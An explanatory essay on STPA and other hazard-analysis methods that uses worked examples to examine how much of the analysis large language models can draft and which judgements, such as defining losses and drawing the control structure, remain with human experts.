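# Using large language models in hazard analysis, and what it leaves to human experts

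## Hazard analysis and the four steps of STPA

Hazard analysis is the work of finding out how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers do it for aircraft, cars, railways, chemical plants and medical devices, and lately for large software services. They return to it throughout a system's life, from early design to the end of operation. Several industrial standards prescribe it, including ISO 26262 for cars, EN 50126 for railways and ARP4761 for civil aircraft (Diemert and Weber, 2023, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*). Much of it is guided brainstorming, so the outcome depends heavily on who takes part.

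STPA has to combine a domain expert's knowledge of the system and how people use it with a method expert's knowledge of how to carry out the analysis correctly. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a division of labour in which software teams start analysing their own systems and a method expert joins them later. Method experts are scarce and slow to train. Newcomers need mentoring until they have experience, and most people who attended Google's three-day workshop did not go on to try an analysis of their own system.

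Hazard analysis produces a record of hazards, their possible causes and the means of preventing them. Engineers turn its entries into safety requirements (things the system must or must not do), design changes and tests. They also use the record in the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If nobody finds a hazard, the safety case contains no argument or evidence about it but looks just as complete.

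Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft much of this record. A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Likely wording isn't always true, so an answer can read smoothly and be wrong. In Diemert and Weber's 2023 test on a water heater, for example, ChatGPT wrote that the valve letting water into the tank has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving it.

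Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that a systematic method increases the share of an analysis that language models could do, and so reduces the burden on human domain experts. Whether that is right depends on what an analyst does at each step of STPA.

### Four established methods

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) grew out of work at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s. A team divides a process plant into sections and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to quantities such as flow and temperature. Each pairing that makes sense ("no flow", "high temperature") is a deviation from the intended design, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and the safeguards already in place. A medium-sized chemical plant, with roughly 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, needs about forty meetings.

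In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. For example, a pump may stop, leak or run too fast.

In a fault tree, the analyst instead starts at the top with a single unwanted event, such as a ruptured tank, and works down through the failures that could cause it. The analyst links these failures with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. If the probability of each failure at the bottom is known, the analyst can use the tree to calculate the probability of the event at the top.

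ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in the design of a car's electronic systems. Analysts combine a malfunction, such as braking that the driver did not ask for, with a driving situation, such as a busy motorway. They rate each resulting hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could cope. They then use these ratings to assign the event an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or the mark QM if it needs no special safety measures.

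### Accidents in which no component fails

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on a different idea of what an accident is from the one behind older methods. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the underlying theory in the early 2000s, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard account of the method. Leveson and Thomas object that the older methods take a system apart, or lay an accident out as a chain of events, and then look for the part or link that broke. That works if the parts behave independently and act the same alone as they do together, but software and people often do neither.

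The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors in the legs. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced a false signal, as sensors of that kind normally do. The software requirements did not mention this, and the lander was lost when the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) uses STPA's terms to explain that misleading feedback left the computer with an incorrect model of where the spacecraft was, and the computer then gave a command that would have been correct on the ground.

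*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives a more everyday example from Google, the design of a program that puts road closures on Google Maps. The program receives a file of current closures, compares it with the previous file, and sends only the differences to the map. Suppose that 25th Street first appears as closed in the second file, but the update never reaches the map. The third file also lists 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and never sends the closure again. The flaw is the assumption that the previous file matches the map. Klein and colleagues say that no component failed, although a lost update is a kind of failure. But it is an ordinary one that a sound design would tolerate, and making any single component more reliable would not remove the flaw.

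STPA therefore treats accidents as failures to control a system adequately. Broken parts are one possible reason for poor control, alongside missing feedback, mistaken requirements and conflicting orders. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method and cite presentations at MIT workshops as evidence, so the claim deserves some caution. Mylius, who also favours STPA, says more modestly that other systematic approaches may arrive at similar outcomes.

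### The four steps on a water heater

In a household hot-water tank, an electric element heats the water, a thermometer measures its temperature, and a small controller switches the element on and off to keep the water at 55 °C.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept. This example needs only one, L-1: someone who uses the water is injured or becomes ill. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The example includes H-1: water leaves the tank hotter than 65 °C [L-1]. The worst case might be a small child under a shower with no mixing valve.

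The definition excludes some entries that may look like hazards. "The thermometer breaks" is a cause of a hazard and belongs in a later step. "The tank contains hot water" is the normal state of a working heater, so it is not something to prevent. Other methods define "hazard" differently. In ISO 26262, for example, a hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from a malfunction.

Defining hazards as states has a practical benefit, because a state can last. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage that began when a program for trimming unused computing quotas received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service. The program scheduled a cut to the service's quota and delayed it for several weeks as a precaution, but no engineer received notice of the cut before it took effect. During those weeks the system was in a hazardous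 state that somebody could have ended.

**Step 2** is to model the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, the commands sent and the feedback returned. The heater's control structure has four levels. The householder, at the top, sets the desired temperature. The controller takes that setting and can give two control actions, "heater on" and "heater off". Below the controller is the heating element, and below that is the water in the tank. Commands go down through the levels, and feedback goes up from the thermometer to the controller and from a small display to the householder.

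The controller also contains a control algorithm, which is its rule for choosing a command, and a process model, which is its stored estimate of the state of the tank. The order of the levels reflects authority. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein uses nearly the same example of a person, a thermostat, a boiler and a room, and points out that the thermostat controls the boiler but not the person.

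The control structure shows functions and omits physical layout, such as pipes and wiring. Deciding how much else to omit takes practice. Holthaus found that the right level of abstraction was a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop. A typical control structure for a Google system, according to Holthaus, has 10 to 15 boxes.

In step 3, the analyst identifies **unsafe control actions**, which lead to a hazard in some context because they are missing, wrongly given, mistimed, or applied for the wrong duration. The analyst makes a table that pairs every control action with each of these four possibilities. With two control actions, the table has eight cells, and the analyst must fill each one or give a reason for leaving it empty.

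| Control action | Not given | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | No route to H-1 | UCA-1: Controller gives "heater on" when the outgoing water is already at 55 °C or more [H-1] | UCA-2: Controller gives "heater on" too early, before the tank has refilled after a repair [H-1] | Not applicable |
| Heater off | UCA-3: Controller does not give "heater off" when the outgoing water has reached 55 °C [H-1] | No route to H-1 | UCA-4: Controller gives "heater off" more than 30 minutes after the outgoing water reaches 55 °C [H-1] | Not applicable |

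The duration cells do not apply because each command is momentary. The table still covers an element that stays on too long, as a "heater off" command that came late or never came. If the designer had used one continuous "enable" signal, as Diemert and Weber did for their heater, the duration cell would need an entry.

Leveson and Thomas prescribe five parts for each entry: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context, and a link to the hazard. The context matters most, because "heater on" is harmless or dangerous depending on how hot the water is. The context has to describe the true state of the tank, not the state in the controller's process model, which step 4 covers. An entry stays in the table even if the tank has a safety valve meant to prevent the harm, because the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the valve may not work.

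Turning an entry around gives a safety constraint. From UCA-3 comes: the controller must give "heater off" when the outgoing water reaches 55 °C.

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a correct one would not be carried out. Analysts have found this step the hardest to do in an orderly way. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly to guide newcomers who get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach it as four classes of scenario. Applied to UCA-3, they come out as follows:

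- The controller receives a correct temperature and still does not give "heater off", perhaps because its program waits for several identical readings.
- The temperature that the controller receives is wrong, late or missing.
- The controller gives "heater off", but the command never reaches the element because of a loose wire.
- The element receives "heater off" and goes on heating because its switch has stuck.

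Each of these headings needs a concrete scenario. One for the wrong temperature might begin with someone drawing a little hot water many times in a row. Each time, cold water flows in at the bottom of the tank, where the thermometer sits. The reading stays low, so the controller keeps the element on, and the water at the top gets hotter with every draw. The controller does not give "heater off" [UCA-3], and the next person to open the tap gets water above 65 °C [H-1]. The thermometer, controller and element have all worked as designed, so a list of component failures would not include this scenario. The remedy is to change the design by adding a second thermometer at the outlet.

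The finished analysis links every item to the one before it, and Mylius shows how a safety case can follow the same links. In the heater example, the claim that nobody gets hurt would rest on a claim that water never leaves the heater above 65 °C. That claim would rest on claims that each unsafe control action cannot happen. The lowest level would be evidence, such as test results for the second thermometer.

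### What an analysis costs

The most quoted figure comes from a pilot at Google, which first used STPA in 2020. Mylius reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects, and that finding these before launch would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made this judgement itself, in hindsight, and "part-time" doesn't specify how many hours the engineers worked. Later analyses there seem to have gone faster. Thomas and colleagues report that 26 engineer-hours of analysis revealed seven critical design flaws in the road-closure program, after reviewers had already approved its design. That system is small, and the 26 hours presumably exclude the time the method expert had spent learning STPA.

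### Precision and recall

Researchers commonly judge a list of hazards or unsafe control actions by its precision and recall, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct items that the list includes.

Suppose that a language model receives the description of the water heater and lists five unsafe control actions. Scorers compare the list with a reference analysis made by human experts, which here is the table above. Three of the items match UCA-1, UCA-3 and UCA-4. The fourth is a "heater off" command that lasts too long, which makes no sense for a momentary command. The fifth is that the controller does not give "heater on" while the water is lukewarm, and the scorers mark it wrong because lukewarm water does not scald anyone. Three of the five items are correct, so precision is 60%. The model missed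 UCA-2, so it found three of the four unsafe control actions in the table, and recall is 75%.

Now someone remembers Legionella, bacteria that multiply in lukewarm water and can cause a serious form of pneumonia in people who breathe in spray from a shower. The analysis needs a second hazard, H-2: water stays lukewarm in the tank for days. It adds at least three more unsafe control actions: "heater on" not given while the water is lukewarm, "heater on" given days too late, and "heater off" given while the water is still lukewarm. The model's fifth item now counts as correct. Although the model's list hasn't changed, its precision rises to four out of five, or 80%, and its recall falls to four out of seven, or 57%.

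Recall is harder to measure than precision. A competent reviewer can estimate precision by judging each item on the list, but recall requires a count of everything that should be there, and the analysis would be unnecessary if anybody had that complete list. Published recall figures therefore measure agreement with a particular group of experts, and anything those experts overlooked is either left out of the score or counted against the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by limiting in advance which hazards the model should consider. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were "no more dangerous events" than the ones they had named, because without that sentence it brought up others, such as the water in the tank freezing. This makes scoring easier, but the test no longer covers the search for unlisted hazards.

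STPA's table helps with part of this. Leveson and Thomas say that the list of four ways a control action can be unsafe is provably complete, and a reviewer can easily see whether a cell is blank. But all eight cells of the heater's table had an entry, or a reason for not having one, before anyone thought of bacteria. The omission was in step 1, so it left no blank cell in the table.

Real accidents offer a partial external check on a hazard analysis. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Such a test can show that an analysis missed a known cause, but even an analysis that found it may have missed others.

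## Why a structured method increases the share a language model can do

Mylius discusses language models in four paragraphs of a paper mostly about whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems should adopt STPA. Safety teams write safety cases and risk assessments by hand, which is slow and requires people who know the subject well. Mylius argues that systematic methods, unlike open-ended analysis, break the work into clearly defined sub-tasks and record how each result follows from earlier ones, so that someone can check it later. Mylius concludes that it is therefore more feasible to give a language model part of a systematic analysis, and that doing so makes it practical to analyse more systems.

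Small, well-defined tasks make a model more likely to produce a usable answer, and the record helps a person judge whether it is usable. A method could offer one without the other. A plain checklist, for example, divides the work into small questions, but its answers don't refer to one another, so a reviewer who doubts one of them can't trace its basis.

Mylius says that other systematic methods also make automation easier, and that the main reason to prefer STPA to an unstructured analysis is that it misses fewer causes. Easier automation is an "incidental benefit" that may help to justify the expense. Mylius does not measure how well a model does the work, and cites a warning from Graydon and Lehman (2025), who examined the use of language models to write safety assurance arguments and concluded that the practice should count as experimental until research shows that it works. Mylius replies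 that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could soon be much more reliable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) also links structure to automation, but as a hypothesis. It says that models should suit a rule-based analysis because they are good at recognising patterns and producing structured text, which STPA requires a lot of.

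### From an open request to a grid

The simplest way to use a model is to describe a system and ask for a list of its hazards. According to *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a summary of work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, the answers vary in structure and are hard to trace back to the description or review systematically. An open request also doesn't define when the list is complete. If a model returns twelve hazards, the reader can't tell whether the system has only twelve or the model stopped there because twelve is an ordinary length for a list.

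The institute's researchers built a tool that divides the work between a model and an engineer. The model first expands a short description of the system and derives requirements from it. An engineer reviews these before the model proposes hazards in a fixed format. In a limited case study from manufacturing, the tool's hazards were of higher quality and better organised than those from an off-the-shelf model, and the tool took less expert effort than traditional workshops. Its list was still less complete than one made by experts alone. The structure may not explain all of the improvement, because the tool also retrieved safety documents for the model to use.

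Step 3 of STPA fixes the questions as well as the format. Suppose the control structure for a train's doors contains 30 control actions, divided among the driver, the guard, the automatic door controller and a few others. The table has four cells for each action, with one question per cell, so there are 120 questions. One is when it would be hazardous for the door controller not to give "open doors", and the next is when it would be hazardous to give it. An analyst can put each question to a model separately, along with the list of hazards and the relevant part of the control structure, and require an answer in the standard five parts. A short program can then reject any answer that names no hazard, or one that is not on the list.

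The same program can make sure that no cell stays blank. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software creates a slot for every cell, and the model has to fill it with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. With the grid, a simple loop in the software makes sure every cell is covered, whereas an open request relies on the model to cover everything.

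HAZOP's guide words produce a similar grid, which supports Mylius's remark that the benefit is not unique to STPA. But neither grid covers its whole method. Deciding which outcomes count as losses, for example, involves no table of questions that software could generate.

### What a full grid guarantees

A full grid guarantees that the model received every question and returned something for each, but not that any of the answers is true. *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI*, a set of slides from Purdue University, contains what looks like an unintended example. The sample question asks for the expected safeguards for the deviation "low pressure" in a gas plant's low-pressure separator (a vessel in which gas and liquid separate), caused by an inlet valve that has failed open. The sample answer lists an alarm for a high liquid level and, twice, an automatic function that closes the inlet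 valve when the liquid level is high. Every field of the worksheet would be full, but these safeguards would not correct low pressure, though they might help if the open valve flooded the vessel. The question is odd too, because a valve that lets more gas in would normally raise the pressure.

A wrong "not applicable" is worse than a wrong entry because step 4 starts from the unsafe control actions in the table, so a danger left out of the table is left out of the rest of the analysis. A reviewer may still notice a wrong entry and strike it out. When Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool with the model DeepSeek-V3, eight answers broke off partway, and the software recorded those cells as not applicable. It also logged the incomplete answers, so a reviewer could find them, but a count of blank cells would have found none.

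A cell may also need several entries. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) analyzes an automatic train door controller with three hazards: the doors close on a person in the doorway, they open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or people can't get out in an emergency. The cell for not giving the "open doors" command contains three contexts. Keeping the doors shut leads to none of the hazards at a routine stop, but it traps passengers during an evacuation, and it leaves a person stuck if the doors have just closed on them. A language model that wrote only the evacuation entry would be correct but would omit the case of the person in the doorway.

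### A controller that nobody listed

All 120 cells come from the 30 control actions in the control structure, so a control action missing from that structure leaves no blank cell, just as the forgotten bacteria left none in the water heater's table. Suppose the analysts forgot the maintenance technician, who works on the doors in the depot. The technician has five control actions: take a door out of use, return it to service, switch off the sensor that detects people in the doorway, switch the sensor back on, and adjust how hard the door closes. These would have added 5 × 4 = 20 cells, for a total of 140. The software would show 120 of 120 cells complete, but the analysis would cover only about 86% of the questions.

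One of the absent cells would have contained the question of when it is hazardous for the technician not to switch the sensor back on. This is easy to answer. It is hazardous when the train is about to return to service, because its doors may then close on people. But no later check of the grid can reveal that the question is missing. A reviewer can look for blank cells, poor reasons for "not applicable", entries without a hazard and contradictory entries, and find nothing wrong. A second model that answers the same 120 questions won't reveal the omission either.

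Step 4 gives the analysts another chance. An analyst who asks why the door controller might close the doors on a passenger will consider a sensor that sends no signal, and may then ask who could have switched it off. The analysts can also ask the people who run and repair the trains who works on the doors, which is more direct. In Mylius's proposal for a pilot study, analysts build the control structure from details they collect from people who know the system in depth, and only then derive the unsafe control actions.

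In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, the user supplies a description and a list of candidate control actions, and the model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure without a template to fill in. The tool imposes a strict format only after that. The authors gave the same three system descriptions to models from five vendors, and the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were already old when the paper appeared in July 2026. The software enforced a full grid every time, so the difference must come from how many control actions each model put into the control structure, how many cells it marked as not applicable, or both.

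### Automation before language models

Engineers noticed long before language models that systematic methods suit computers. *Intelligent Systems in Process Safety On the taming of the shrew?* makes nearly the same case as Mylius, though it was written when the leading technology was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. It argues that the analysis of a chemical plant is systematic and logical, and that a large part of it is routine and similar across plants. A program could do that part and free the team for the more complex questions.

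Single, Schmidt and Denecke (2020) report in *Ontology-based computer aid for the automation of HAZOP studies* that researchers had been trying to automate HAZOP for more than 30 years. The first programs applied rules such as "if a substance is flammable, avoid a source of ignition". A second generation added models of how the plant behaves, and a third also drew on stored cases. In all of them, people had to put the relevant knowledge into a form the program could use. For their own program, Single and colleagues defined how substances, equipment, causes, effects and safeguards relate to one another. An explosion, for example, requires an ignition source, and a pressure-vacuum relief valve prevents a storage tank from collapsing. The program's results agreed with the original human worksheets in both quality and quantity, but the team tested it on only one tank, which held hexane, a flammable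 solvent.

The work of entering all this knowledge held the approach back. In *Automation for HAZOP Study*, Elhosary and Moselhi (2024) reviewed 75 studies published between 2010 and 2023. They note that a system of strict rules needs a separate rule for every relationship. Ontologies, the kind of formal model that Single and colleagues used, can take so long to build and contain so many errors that they cost more than an ordinary HAZOP. Elhosary and Moselhi also cite a 2018 review of several expert systems, which found that all of them still needed specialists.

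Automation of STPA developed differently: the software generated the questions and people answered them. Thomas defines a hazardous control action as a combination (S, T, CA, C), where S is the controller, T is whether it provides the command, CA is the command, and C is the context. The context consists of one value for each relevant variable, and the variables come from the wording of the hazards. For providing the "open doors" command, Thomas uses three variables: whether the train is moving or stopped, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. Opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous whatever the other two values are, so four of the contexts fit in one row, and the whole table needs only four rows.

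The program lists every combination, and engineers decide which ones are hazardous. Thomas calls this "a trimming exercise", because the team removes harmless combinations and never has to add a dangerous one. This guarantee is stronger than a grid of cells can give, because it also covers the contexts within each cell. But it holds only if people have entered all the hazards, controllers, commands, variables and values, and if they forget the maintenance technician, the program will miss the technician too.

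Once the engineers have decided, software can do more of the work. Thomas's method turns their answers into formal requirements and flags a conflict if both giving and withholding a command would be hazardous. *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA*, an MIT thesis, describes a tool that simplifies the results and produces requirements that a computer can execute. Editors such as XSTAMPP do less. They keep the diagram, the tables and the links between them in one place, and the analyst writes the entries.

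Language models can fill in the column that Thomas left to the engineers, using a plain description of a train, without anyone first writing rules about doors and evacuations. Unlike the earlier STPA software, they can also propose things that nobody entered, perhaps including the maintenance technician. But they don't guarantee that every combination is kept, as Thomas's program does, and they have no written rules that an expert can read to see why they reached a conclusion, as a rule-based program does. A language model may label a dangerous combination harmless and give a well-written reason.

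### Three meanings of "share"

The share that Mylius expects to grow could be of the items written, the expert hours or the judgements that decide the outcome. These three shares can differ greatly within the same analysis.

The share of items is the easiest to count, and a structured method raises it partly by creating more items. An open discussion of the train doors might end with fifteen written hazards. The grid requires at least 120 answers, many of them routine, and a model can draft them all. HAZOP worksheets are similar. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that can write about 200 rows in 20 minutes.

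How many expert hours this saves depends on how much work the rows need afterwards. Liang and Sin expect engineers to critically review and validate rows instead of drafting them. If each review took three minutes, 200 rows would take ten hours. Experts also may not work less when the model does a larger share. Suppose an unstructured analysis takes 40 expert hours and a structured one would take 100. If a model saves 60 of those 100 hours, it does 60% of the work, but the experts still work 40 hours. They may well get a better analysis for their time, but the larger share alone doesn't establish Mylius's claim that the burden on them falls.

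There may be only a few judgements that decide the outcome, meaning that a different answer would change the design or its safety requirements. In Thomas's table, opening the doors while the train is moving is hazardous, even in an emergency. A note adds the assumption that passengers can escape into the next carriage. Without connecting doors, passengers would have to stay with a fire or jump from a moving train, so Thomas suggests designing the train with a way through to nearby carriages. One row of the table can therefore affect how the manufacturer builds the train. Other decisive judgements come before the table, such as whether to count a delay to passengers as a loss and whether the maintenance technician belongs in the control structure.

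A tool can do much more of the writing than of the deciding. Thomas's program wrote every combination but made none of the judgements about which were hazardous. The division is less clear with a language model, because each answer it writes already contains a judgement, which stands unless somebody overrules it. Suppose that ten judgements decide the outcome of the train analysis, and that experts make nine of them by choosing the losses, drawing the control structure and settling the hard cases. The model has then written all 120 answers but made only a tenth of the decisions. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine leading models often wrote plausible descriptions of hazards in cars but were weak at grading the risk, which is some evidence that models are better at writing than at deciding.

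The experts could save most of their reviewing time if they knew beforehand which cells contained the decisive judgements. But the cell about a fire on a moving train is the same size as the other 119 in the grid, and a model's answer to it may read just as smoothly.

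## Defining losses, hazards and the control structure

The hazards and control actions used in the step 3 grid come from steps 1 and 2. There are rules for judging whether a proposed loss or hazard is well formed, but an analyst who follows all of them can still leave out an important loss or hazard.

### What the two steps ask for

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list everyone with a stake in the system, find out what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. For an airline that values a fleet of usable aircraft, the loss would be "loss of or damage to aircraft". Management, regulators or customers may also dictate losses. A loss needn't involve injury, so lost customer satisfaction and leaked information both count if a stakeholder finds them unacceptable. Analysts should record any loss they exclude.

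The analysts then decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. At a nuclear power station, the wind and the distance to the nearest town affect how many people a radioactive release would harm, but the designers can control only the release, so the hazard is that the plant releases dangerous material. A full hazard statement names the system, the unsafe condition and the losses that follow. An analysis should rarely need more than seven to ten hazards.

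People also make mistakes when defining losses and hazards. Engineers who know other methods sometimes list causes, such as "brake failure" or "hydraulic leak", as hazards. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, an essay about a household smoke alarm, mistakenly omits death in a fire from its four losses, which include a delayed warning and a loss of confidence in the alarm.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate step 2 with an airliner's wheel brakes. The aircraft has to slow down enough after landing, so the analysts ask which parts can slow it and who commands them. The flight crew and an automatic brake controller can both command the wheel brakes. The analysts then assign responsibilities. The crew, for example, must switch off the automatic controller and brake by hand if it malfunctions. To do that, the crew needs a command that switches it off and a signal that shows it has malfunctioned.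 If the design has no such signal, the analysts have found a flaw before they reach step 3.

Telling control from influence also takes judgement. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control responds at once, but the message is feedback, because pilots have no authority over air traffic control.

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA is most efficient when it starts before engineers have made such decisions. At that stage no design document records who controls the brakes, so whoever draws the control structure is partly designing the aircraft.

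### How an early mistake spreads

Leveson and Thomas list the automatic controller applying the brakes during a normal takeoff as one of the aircraft's unsafe control actions. If the analysts' only hazard were "the wheel brakes fail", they would mark that cell in step 3 as not applicable, because the brakes are working. They would then not ask in step 4 why the controller might brake during takeoff, and nobody would write a requirement to prevent it. If the hazard instead described the whole aircraft, such as "aircraft leaves the runway", they would record the unsafe control action in that cell.

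Some early mistakes do less damage. If the analysts label a command as feedback, they miss it in step 3, but in step 4 they consider what happens when feedback is missing or late, which leads them to the same scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say this is why mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. They also expect analysts to revise the hazards as they find new ones in later steps. Step 4 offers no such direct remedy for a controller left out of the control structure, like the train's maintenance technician.

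### The satellite test of 2024

By 2024, John Thomas had heard of teams using ChatGPT to perform STPA on safety-critical systems but could find no careful study of how well it worked. *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) describes a trial of the latest version of ChatGPT at the time. Thomas uploaded the STPA Handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite.

The first list of hazards included many component failures, such as "Thermal Control System Malfunction". Thomas asked ChatGPT to try again, follow the STPA format, and treat the satellite as the system. The second list still included a component failure, an onboard processing unit failing to execute commands correctly, but ChatGPT had put the word "satellite" in front of it. Its response also claimed that the new hazards followed the guideline of describing the state of the system.

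Thomas lists three hazards that human practitioners have identified for satellites: the satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions, it enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit, or it cannot collect or return its mission data. ChatGPT produced two acceptable hazards after 22 prompts and 6,400 words of conversation, so at least one of the three was missing.

| | Newcomer with a facilitator | ChatGPT with a facilitator |
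|---|---|---|
| Rounds of expert review | 1 to 3 | 22 |
| Time to do the work | 10–20 minutes, plus 20–30 minutes to learn | About 120 minutes |
| Facilitator's time | 10–20 minutes | About 120 minutes |

The facilitator is a method expert who guides people through the analysis. Thomas concludes that ChatGPT needed about ten times as much of the facilitator's time as a human learner would, and the figures in the table give a range of six to twelve times. ChatGPT also took about ten times as long as a person to do the work, but that comparison leaves out the time the person spends learning. When learning time is included, a newcomer's first attempt takes 30 to 50 minutes, and ChatGPT took only about two and a half to four times as long. The human figures are Thomas's account of what is typical, and no group of newcomers did the satellite exercise alongside ChatGPT.

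ChatGPT responded to correction differently from a human learner, who will usually find related mistakes unprompted after hearing why a hazard is wrong, and can throw away a bad first attempt. ChatGPT made the smallest change that would satisfy each request, kept its original list when Thomas asked it to start over, and stopped following rules from the handbook soon after a reminder. Explaining the concept had little effect. Dictating the exact words worked, but required a facilitator who already knew the right hazards. Some phrases seemed to come from published examples of STPA, including outdated or incorrect ones. Thomas thought most of the wrong answers would look reasonable to someone untrained in STPA.

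Thomas used only simple, natural prompts, because others had proposed using such prompts, and did not try to develop better ones. Thomas also had only one conversation, about one system, so the results don't provide an error rate. Thomas expected ChatGPT to improve but did not know when, or whether, it would be good enough.

### Models alone and models with a guide

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out risk assessments without human help, using both STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). In FRAM, the analyst maps the functions that make up everyday work and looks at how ordinary variation in several of them can combine to cause an accident. Kaya and colleagues compared how comprehensive the answers were and how closely they followed the format in the prompts. ChatGPT generally did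 better on both.

Neither model used systems thinking, however, and neither followed up on its own answers to earlier prompts. The second failing is serious on its own in STPA, because each step has to use the results of the one before. For example, the control structure has to take account of the hazards already listed.

*How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, published online in October 2024) objects to testing chatbots on their own, because they are designed to be used in conversation. The paper works through two examples and reflects on the process, without scoring it. In the first, an analyst who knew the subject asked Google Bard to map how an English hospital arranges an emergency CT scan. Bard listed eight functions, from requesting the scan to documenting it. The list was sensible but generic, and it omitted how the patient gets from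 the emergency department to the scanner. When the analyst pointed this out, Bard added three functions: requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and moving the patient.

Other gaps were harder to close. FRAM links functions through six aspects, such as inputs, resources and timing, and Bard left many aspects unconnected to any other function, even after it was prompted to fix this. It described variation mostly as mistakes and people not following protocols. It missed a trade-off that Sujan and colleagues point out. A radiologist has to divide the day between assessing new requests and reporting on finished scans, and may prefer not to interrupt a difficult report, so a new request waits even though nobody has made an error.

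The second example was about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. The analysts knew little about air traffic control and hoped that ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, would supply that knowledge. The model listed 14 functions, few of them organisational. It placed takeoff clearance before the taxi to the runway and made that clearance the signal to start taxiing. Crews normally taxi out on a separate clearance and then wait for permission to take off, and confusing the two is one way to cause a runway incursion. Sujan and colleagues do not comment on the order, but they warn that a model will leave gaps, which an analyst without domain knowledge may not notice.

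### Newer models and design documents

Most tools for automating STPA leave the first two steps to people. The 2025 tool in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* takes the losses, the hazards and an image of the control structure from engineers, and GPT-4o then writes the later entries. Its developers concentrated on steps 3 and 4 because the number of entries grows fastest there. They also argue that STPA suits language models because the domain is closed, meaning that an engineer can give the model a complete description of the system as input. That argument applies only after someone has done steps 1 and 2.

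A Brazilian and Swedish team tried to automate step 1 by further training Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, to extract losses, hazards and safety constraints from concept-of-operations documents. These documents describe what a planned system is for and how people will use it. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (Martins, da Silva and colleagues), presented at an aerospace congress in October 2025, reports precision of about 80% and recall of about 81%. The slides for the talk (da Silva, Martins and colleagues, 2025) give about 89% for both and do not explain the difference.

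Either figure looks much better than the satellite test result, but only 35 of the 134 documents were real. The team had ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produce the other 99, along with their losses and hazards. The scores therefore mostly measure how closely one model can reproduce what two others wrote, and much less how well it would agree with experts about a real aircraft.

The same team built a second program that checks whether a sentence follows the handbook's rules. It was correct for 90% of losses and 96% of constraints, but only 79% of hazards. This evidence is firmer because people with three to four years of STPA experience had verified the labels. The results suggest that software can catch many badly written hazards, including some of the component failures that ChatGPT kept proposing in 2024.

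The most informative figures for step 2 come from Tetteh and colleagues, whose tool has the model build the control structure. In a second comparison, they gave several models the same 227-word description of an AI-assisted safety tool. GPT-4o's analysis had 48 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4's had 248. These totals appear to include cells marked as not applicable, because the software creates one constraint for each real entry and there were only 38 and 241 constraints. If so, at four cells per control action, GPT-4o's control structure had 12 control actions and Claude Sonnet 4's had 62, and nearly all of the difference arose in step 2.

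No expert drew a control structure for the same system, so the larger one isn't necessarily better. The structure with 12 control actions may leave out whole controllers, and the one with 62 may be too detailed, like a list of every switch in a cockpit. Leveson and Thomas would start with a broad command, such as one to climb.

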